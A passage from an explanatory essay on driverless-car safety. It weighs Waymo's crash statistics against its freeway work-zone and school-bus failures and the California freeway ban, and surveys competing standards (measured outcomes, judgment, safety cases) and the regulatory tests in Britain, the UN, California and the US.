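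In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo car was empty, so nobody inside it could be hurt. Jang studied driverless cars from several companies, looking at crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the crashes with a driverless car and 66 percent of those with only human drivers. When Jang included only driverless cars with passengers, the first figure rose to 44 percent. Empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-only crashes.

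Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags open have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. So empty cars can't explain most of the reduction, though they make some crashes less harmful.

Another criticism is that Waymo's figures reflect the work of remote assistants as well as the cars. The company says that when a car is in an unusual situation, these people provide information "to help contextualize its surroundings." The combined record is the right one for someone deciding whether to ride, but it is weaker evidence about what the software understands, because some of the context may have come from a person. Waymo's page does not give the number of crashes or injuries that this help prevented.

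Most of the crash data also come from the companies. Jang had a language model read their written accounts and compared its answers with the recorded points of impact. In 26 crashes, the impact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's answer matched in only 7, apparently because it followed the company's framing. The same framing could affect the IIHS study, since its researchers relied on the same kind of account. It is less of a concern for serious injuries, which Waymo checks against police reports. If a police report has not arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown, so the count of three could still rise.

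The comparison group includes all human drivers, even drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a fair picture of how people drive, but add that outperforming this group does not make a driverless service "safe". Alert, sober drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

### Why Tesla's record is not comparable

Companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes but not the miles those cars travel. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for any other company. Tesla's crash reports therefore don't show whether its robotaxis crash more or less often than people do.

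Tesla publishes the distance between crashes for its driver assistance, but a human supervises that driving. Suppose the system would crash every 100,000 miles on its own, and supervisors prevent 98 percent of those crashes. The cars would then crash once every 5 million miles. A driverless system that crashed once every million miles would have five times the published crash rate, even though its software would crash only a tenth as often as Tesla's without supervision.

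Supervisors may also miss more than is assumed in that example. Cummings told Physics Today that in her four-hour driving simulations, people's brain activity fell after about 20 minutes, even when they were driving. Her team also drove several recent car models at an inflatable pedestrian dummy at 40 miles per hour, a couple of hundred times in all, with the driver's hands off the wheel. One system on the market, which she did not name, could not reliably detect the dummy.

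NHTSA has opened investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving. One, opened in October 2024, followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million cars and reports of the system running red lights or entering the wrong lane. Both concern driver assistance, where a driver should have intervened, so each crash involved at least two failures, one by the system and one by the driver. The investigations identify situations worth testing, but they don't provide a crash rate to compare with Waymo's.

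### School buses and dead traffic lights

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may cross in front of it. Drivers must wait whether or not they see a child, so the rule also protects children they haven't seen. In the fall of 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. By early December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year, and it said five of them came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem.

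Waymo then recalled more than 3,000 cars, which meant updating their software. The remote worker's wrong answer in Austin came in January, after that recall. The worker was partly at fault, but the car had requested help because it could not resolve the question itself. It is also hard to call a stopped school bus unforeseeable, since it is large, brightly marked and subject to a well-known rule.

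On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Cummings told Physics Today that the cars caused gridlock because they were waiting for their remote operators. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that they had sent requests for confirmation faster than its staff could handle them.

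If Waymo's count is right, the cars usually handled dark signals correctly. The failure came from the number of requests for help. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and cars send 12, then after an hour 120 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 12 minutes. Stopped cars also block other cars, which may then need help too. A person driving through the city would soon have realized that the lights were out everywhere and stopped treating each junction as a separate problem. Waymo's cars could get the same information over the fleet's shared network, but someone has to design them to use it.

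### Freeway work zones

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, the first company in the United States to do so, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. The trouble began the following spring:

- **April 2026:** Cars entered closed freeway sections in Phoenix six times, once on April 11 and five times on April 19.
- **May:** Seven more cars did so in the San Francisco area, and Waymo suspended freeway rides.
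- **June:** Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, all those running its fifth-generation driving system.
- **Late July:** Freeway rides resumed.
- **November 5:** Three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.
- **November 6:** A car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.
- **November 11:** California's freeway ban took effect.

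The American Bazaar (2026) reports 13 incursions before the recall. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, cars drove past signs marking a closed ramp. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, states that a car might fail to recognize a work zone or might enter one by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

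A car that swerves into a closed lane to keep clear of a truck may have detected the cones but given them too little weight. Better detection would not fix that. The software would also have to account for the possibility that people are standing in the closed lane, which makes entering it worse than braking hard behind the truck.

Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported Waymo's return to freeways on July 29. The return lasted a little over three months. The police incident on November 6 was what California officers call a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all lanes so that nobody reaches a hazard further ahead. The road just beyond the patrol cars is clear, and the hazard may be out of sight. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.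 Human drivers rarely need to be told not to overtake the police in that situation. The car wash question tests the same kind of unstated condition, but with much less at stake.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, issued its order because Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", its spokesman Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). He said that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered work zones with workers and equipment present, and had continued to do so after earlier restrictions and corrections. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

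Waymo said the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It nevertheless stopped all freeway rides, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as its two Californian markets. It continues to test on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reported on November 18 that the agency had given no timetable.

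Something similar happened with flooded roads. SFist (2026) reported in May that Waymo had suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into floodwater, two weeks after a recall for the same problem.

### How both records can be true

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, responded to the IIHS study in a statement carried by Smart Cities Dive. He asked people to judge driverless cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a viral video. This is sound advice for judging how often the cars crash, but crash data leave out most of the failures above. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the work zones were. Crash data also don't count a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone, or one that blocks a junction.

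Even failures that cause injuries can barely change an average. Suppose a car met a certain situation once every million miles, mishandled it every time, and injured someone one time in ten. This would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77. The human benchmark is 3.77, so Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall from 82 to 80 percent. A system could therefore fail in that situation every time and still have an excellent overall record, because ordinary driving makes up nearly all the miles.

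A large total also says less about rare events than it seems to. If events happen at a constant average rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

P(no events) = e^(−λn)

This chance falls to 5 percent when λn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. So after n miles without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one event by then.

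Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but they could still have been more deadly than human drivers. The human drivers in the IIHS study were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Given Waymo's record, the upper bound on its rate was 3 per 50 million miles, or one every 17 million, which is 2.7 times the human rate. Waymo says that it still lacks the miles to report deaths separately. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) notes that more severe events take more miles to measure because they are rarer.

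The same rule applies to a type of situation, with n as the number of times the car has encountered it. Suppose a fleet encounters a closed road once every 100,000 miles (an invented figure). In 271.3 million miles, it would encounter about 2,700 closures. If it handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3/2,700, or one failure in 900 closures.

How often the cars would enter a closed road depends on where they drive next. On roads where closures are 100 times as common, one failure in 900 closures would mean one every 900,000 miles. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week there could enter a closed road about four times a week. Closures also differ. If only 30 of the 2,700 used trucks and flares instead of cones, the cars could have handled all 30 correctly and still have a failure rate of 10 percent at closures of that kind.

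Waymo's record on city streets was strong evidence about how its cars drove there, including at intersections that are hard for people. When Waymo moved to freeways, that record provided little information about how the cars would respond to a closed ramp at 65 miles per hour, because it was an average over city streets.

### When failures return after a fix

A skeptic can say the repeated failures show that the cars learn examples without learning the principle behind them. A person who knows that workers close a road because they are standing in it doesn't need a separate lesson for each arrangement of signs and cones. If Waymo's engineers taught the network to recognize the closures it had missed in April and May, and it failed to handle a new one in November, then the update didn't teach it the principle. The school buses fit this reading too, because some of the cars kept passing them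 after an update meant to prevent it.

An engineer can reply that a fix may work well without working every time. If the cars had entered 13 of the 10,000 closures they encountered before the recall and 3 of 30,000 after it (the totals are invented), their failure rate would have fallen from 0.13 to 0.01 percent. The three cars on Route 101 ran related software and entered the same closure, so their errors may count as one failure that happened three times. People drive into work zones too, and nobody has published a human rate to compare with Waymo's.

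The reply is correct but incomplete, and only Waymo can complete it, by publishing how many closures its cars have met and handled correctly. Until then, the recurring failures are moderate evidence for the skeptic, because they count against the claim that the cars have a general and reliable grasp of why a road is closed. The cars may still have a partial grasp, since a network can contain the right principle and another calculation can override it. The wording of the recall notice suggests this may have happened in some cases.

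These explanations predict different patterns of failure. If the network has learned only what particular closures look like, failures should concentrate on unfamiliar layouts, and the car's records should often show that it detected no closure. If the network recognizes closures but gives them too little weight, the records should show that it detected the closure, and failures should occur mainly when another hazard is competing with the closure. Waymo has the recordings to check this for every incursion, and could rerun each one in simulation with the cones moved or the competing truck removed.

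## What should be required before such systems are used where errors injure people

Waymo's cars had a low crash rate on city streets, but they repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes before California banned them from freeways. People disagree about what a company should have to show before such a system is used. Cummings holds that a system needs judgment before anyone trusts it with lives. Another view is that a good safety record is enough, whatever the system understands. Safety engineers want a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and limits that keep it to that use.

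### Judgment as a precondition

In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings called judgment under uncertainty "a key precursor to real knowledge". She developed the idea in a 2025 position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, which ranks four levels of reasoning by how much uncertainty they can handle. A drone needs skill to stay level and rules to photograph an assigned area. It needs knowledge when no rule fits, as when a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American drone in 2023 and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for protecting itself, and delays kept its remote crew from intervening.

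Expertise, the highest level, is for cases where important facts may be unknowable. In 1991 US commanders had to decide whether an Iraqi plant with a sign in English calling it a baby milk factory was making biological weapons. They bombed it, and people still argue about whether it was a legitimate target.

Cummings argues that drones and self-driving cars have not reached the two higher levels, which is why people supervise them remotely. She thinks generative AI adds to the uncertainty by generating false information. She would prohibit using it to control weapons or in any other system whose failure can injure or kill people.

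Much of her evidence about language models is out of date. She cites tests in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, planned successfully in about 12 percent of attempts, and she writes that generative AI struggles with mathematics. Her evidence about cars is less dated. Federal crash reports describe several cases in which a truck reversed to make room for a tight turn and hit a self-driving car that failed to back out of the way as most drivers would.

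Her rule also covers more than she seems to intend. She writes that self-driving cars do not contain generative AI, "at least for now", but Waymo's cars already use a model trained with Gemini for rare scenes. Taken literally, her rule would require Waymo to remove that model from its cars, which have the best-documented safety record.

Before she would lift the prohibition, developers would have to be able to predict when a system is likely to hallucinate, and they would need physical test ranges to try it out. For example, if false detections were more common in tunnels because of shadows, brighter headlights might help. She does not make understanding part of the condition, so engineers can check it without deciding whether the car understands tunnels.

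Cummings asks regulators to set operating boundaries for self-driving cars and to issue permits based on them. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) prefers strict testing to an outright ban even for AI-enabled weapons in general, though she calls generative AI highly unsuitable for them. Her position on cars is therefore close, in practice, to that of the safety engineers.

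### Measured outcomes

If a self-driving car injures fewer people than the drivers it replaces, its lack of understanding does not seem to harm anyone. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, call being safer than human drivers *positive risk balance* and report that Waymo and Cruise both relied on this criterion more than any other when presenting their safety to the public. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a US law-review article, gives a "qualified yes" to robotaxis replacing the personal car as the dominant form of transport. One of its reasons is that robotaxi fleets will probably stay newer than other vehicles, which does not depend on what the software understands.

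This position is strong where the measurements apply. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on the same streets. Anyone who wants to keep the cars off those streets until they understand context has to justify about three extra injury crashes for every million miles that people drive instead.

But an error rate is an average over particular streets, weather and software. To claim that a system understands road closures is to predict how it will handle closures it has never met. Suppose a fleet moves a share u of its driving into new conditions. If its crash rate is r in the old conditions and h in the new ones, its overall rate is

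(1 − u) r + u h

If r is 0.67 and u is 5 percent, the overall rate stays below the human average of 3.77 until h passes about 63 crashes per million miles, or 17 times the human average. h can't be calculated from the old record, and a rule based only on the overall average would let the company continue even if h were very high.

Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes a similar point with an extreme hypothetical in which self-driving cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman expects the public to reject this, with good reason. Protecting the children doesn't require giving up the 30,000 lives saved, which a defender of measured outcomes can cite, because a company that knows its cars fail at school crosswalks can keep them away from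 schools until it has fixed the fault.

Koopman adds that any software update or new service area can make past statistics less reliable for predicting future performance. So even someone who cares only about outcomes needs a reason to expect a good record to continue. That reason could be evidence that the system responds to the right facts, or a limit that keeps it in familiar conditions.

### An argued case for a stated use

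A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a company that has to show its cars stay out of closed lanes, the objective might be at most one entry per 100,000 closures. The argument might be that the cars detect closures, avoid them even when another hazard is close, and stop if they enter one by mistake. Each step would need evidence from simulation, test tracks or recorded driving. If the scope is city streets, the company has to extend the argument before it sends cars onto a freeway.

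The engineering standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough, which is the kind of failure that concerns Cummings. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a software bug. Under ISO 21448, a design can fall short because the engineers left something out of the requirements or because the technology has a limit, such as how far a sensor can detect objects. ISO 21448 calls both *functional insufficiencies*, and it calls a condition that turns one into dangerous behavior a *triggering condition*. In the Cruise bus crash, the insufficiency was software that assumed a normal bus, and the triggering condition was the articulated bus.

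Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for hazardous scenarios that nobody has identified yet, and keep reducing them until the remaining risk is not unreasonable. They assume that a car acts on incomplete and noisy information. Cummings is right that this is a serious weakness, but it does not by itself make a system unfit for use under the standard, because fitness depends on how much risk remains. Koopman and Widen object that the method depends on engineers being able to make their specifications complete enough before deployment, which is doubtful on public roads.

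UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a company to consider the total risk of the whole system, not just each hazard separately. But the company also defines what "safe" means in its own safety case. That gives it an incentive to choose a definition that is easy to meet, so someone independent needs to review the result. *Safety cases for frontier AI* concedes that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

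Koopman would therefore require a company to meet several minimum standards. Its cars should do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven ones, should not shift risk onto pedestrians or any other group, and should not drive in ways for which a person would lose their license. They should also drive as defensively as a competent commercial driver. A very low crash rate could not make up for failing one of these standards. These requirements prevent the school-crosswalk outcome, but each one added can delay a system that would reduce injuries. Some of Koopman's requirements, such as not drawing passengers away from safer public transit, concern transport policy more than the driving system.

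None of these requirements is stated in terms of understanding, although defensive driving comes close. On the Center for Auto Safety's podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman observed that drivers' reflexes slow with age while their fatal crash rates keep falling until around 60. He thinks this is because experienced drivers avoid trouble before they need to react. Other differences between young and old drivers could contribute, but the pattern is a good reason to test anticipation as well as reaction time.

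### What the safeguards do in place of judgment

A limited operating domain lets people make some judgments in advance. If a company does not allow its cars to drive in snow, the cars do not need a way to handle a snowstorm. But someone has to notice when conditions fall outside the domain. Koopman and Widen point out that in older safety engineering this was a person's job. A pilot, for example, is supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has to detect such conditions by itself, sometimes with little warning. They describe a driver-assistance system that was involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles. The crashes injured 15 people and killed one, and the common theme was that neither the system's limits nor the driver's attention was properly enforced. A domain defined by roads, speeds and weather also includes driving past a school at drop-off time unless someone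 thinks to exclude it.

Waymo added its separate layer for checking planned paths partly because, when a single network turns camera images into steering commands, it is hard to trace how it reaches a decision. But the layer is also an AI system, so it can make mistakes too.

How much a checker helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the planner. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the planner proposes a dangerous path once in 10,000 situations and the checker independently misses one in 100 of those paths. A dangerous path then gets through once in a million situations. If instead half of the planner's errors involve an object that the checker can't detect either, one gets through about once in 20,000 situations. A checker can also approve a path that is physically clear but wrong in context. On Interstate 280, the road beyond the police holding back traffic was clear,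 so a collision check alone might not have stopped the car from trying to pass them.

Remote assistance restores human judgment only if all five steps that Koopman (2026) lists succeed. The car has to detect that something is unusual and reduce the risk, get a call through, and reach a skilled person who is free. That person then has to understand the situation and have the authority to act. If each step independently worked 95 percent of the time, the whole chain would work only 77 percent of the time.

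Waymo's car in San Antonio did not reduce the risk enough when it reached floodwater, and too few staff were available during the San Francisco power cut. On the Center for Auto Safety podcast, Koopman described a Waymo car that stopped at a traffic light and sent a human assistant a query about whether the light was red. The assistant wrongly answered that it was green, the car went, and someone on a light motorcycle crashed while trying to avoid the car. Koopman argues that a person whose mistake can cause a crash is in effect a driver.

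A car that can't resolve a situation or get help quickly can stop, pulling over first if possible. Engineers call the resulting state a *minimal risk condition*, but the risk is minimal only if stopping or pulling over suits the situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian, pulled toward the side of the road and dragged the person 20 feet. Stopping can also put other people at risk. Koopman and Widen cite 74 San Francisco Fire Department reports of robotaxis interfering with the department's work.

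In driver assistance, a human supervisor is supposed to supply the judgment the system lacks. *The AI Danger In the Making*, from the human factors society HFES, lists the usual problems with people overseeing automation: they lose track of the situation, perform worse when they have to intervene, let the system's output bias their decisions, and gradually lose the skills needed to take over. Cummings adds that false alarms can overload remote operators, who may then follow the system's recommendation without question. These problems are worst when the supervisor has only seconds to act. A car that stops somewhere safe before asking for help gives people more time.

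Except for the path checker, all these safeguards depend on someone or something noticing that the situation is unusual. They reduce how often a car needs judgment, but a car that doesn't notice a closed road won't stop or ask for help.

### The legal tests

| Rules | Status | What companies must achieve | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Draft principles, June 2026 | Safety equivalent to careful and competent human drivers | Behavior in tests, then yearly monitoring of the fleet |
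| United Nations | Draft as of June 2026 | Safety at least equal to a competent and careful human driver | Safety case, review of test methods, checks on how the company manages safety |
| California | Adopted April 2026 | Demonstrated safety within a permitted domain | Test miles, safety case, incident reports |
| US federal | In force | Compliance with vehicle standards and no defect that poses an unreasonable risk | Vehicle tests, patterns of crashes or dangerous behavior |

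The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the British standard, a careful and competent driver, is higher than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The ten draft principles describe behavior, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and cooperating with emergency services. The government decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because too few self-driving cars will be on British roads in the next few years to measure performance against it, and crash figures arrive only after a vehicle has been authorized. The consultation on the principles closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

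The government reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers in tests will be as safe as such drivers on the road. This is reasonable for a person because driving abilities usually go together. Queloz and Beckmann's warning about language models applies here, since a network can pass the tested cases and fail in a similar one. Two of the draft principles reduce the problem by requiring a vehicle to recognize its own limits and any comparison with human drivers to use comparable places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's American record would therefore not be enough to authorize its cars in London.

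The draft UN regulation sets nearly the same standard and requires a safety case. The British government expected it to take effect in early 2027, if adopted.

California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy a driverless car, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That is too little to prove much about injuries. At the human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car would have an 83 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Even a car with ten times that rate would have a 15 percent chance. Most of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the safety case that California also requires.

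The new rules also let the state respond to particular failures. Until April, the only formal penalty for breaking the rules was to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV can now instead limit a company's fleet size or the roads, hours or weather in which its cars operate. Companies must report each time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it, how long it was stuck, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. The DMV had previously learned of such cases only from social media and the news. Since July 1, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, according to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty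 Deployment* (2026).

Federal regulators mostly act after problems appear. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA looks for a violation of its vehicle standards or a defect it can link to a pattern of harm, and has not historically judged whether a vehicle is safer overall than human drivers. In its 2026 investigation of the Santa Monica collision, the agency goes a little further and examines whether the Waymo car used appropriate caution near a school.

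Several of these rules require behavior that depends on context, though none requires a system to understand anything. Britain left explainability out of its principles, to deal with it elsewhere. Under the British draft, a vehicle should predict hazards and take "contextually appropriate action". Regulators could test this by changing one fact at a time, as researchers did with the car wash question. For example, a car could approach the same cones with and without an open lane beside them. Such tests would give better evidence than test miles about how the car will behave in situations that nobody has measured, though they would not settle what it understands.

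### Robots, medicine and weapons

A language model that directs a robot can describe the right action and still produce an unsafe movement. Similarly, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 often wrote that the car should slow down for a pedestrian but planned too little braking. Separate limits on speed and force would carry over from cars to household robots, but a home has no traffic laws or lane markings, and the harm often depends on what an action means. For example, handing a bottle of pills to a toddler is dangerous even though the movement is the same as handing it to an adult. Koopman thinks it is impractical to train on enough unusual cases, and criticizes the tendency to treat human intervention as a failure of the technology.

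Cummings cites a study in which GPT-4 averaged between 43 and 68 percent on complex eye diagnoses, far below trainee doctors. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, and they measure test accuracy rather than injuries. She also warns about speech transcription systems that invent text, because a false sentence in a medical record could affect a patient's treatment.

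Doctors already rely on measured outcomes when they prescribe drugs that work in trials, although nobody fully understands how some of them work. Researchers also report which patients a trial included, much as developers define the scope of a safety case. But unlike a drug, a language model can change after testing, because its developer can update it at any time. Its advice can also change with how a patient words the question.

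Errors are also harder to count in medicine than on the road. A car crash is usually obvious, and Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive. A patient who follows bad advice at home may never learn it was wrong, and outsiders don't know how many people asked similar questions. Declining to answer isn't always safe either, because someone with chest pain may wait instead of calling an ambulance. But medicine often allows more time than driving does, so a doctor can check a diagnosis against other evidence before acting on it.

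Measured error rates are least useful for weapons, because an enemy will look for situations that the tests did not cover, such as a factory with a misleading sign. A nuclear reactor is a much more controlled environment, but serious accidents are too rare for any operating record to show how well a language model handles them. Cummings's argument against giving language models control is strongest in these two settings, because a safety case would need evidence about situations for which nobody has a record.
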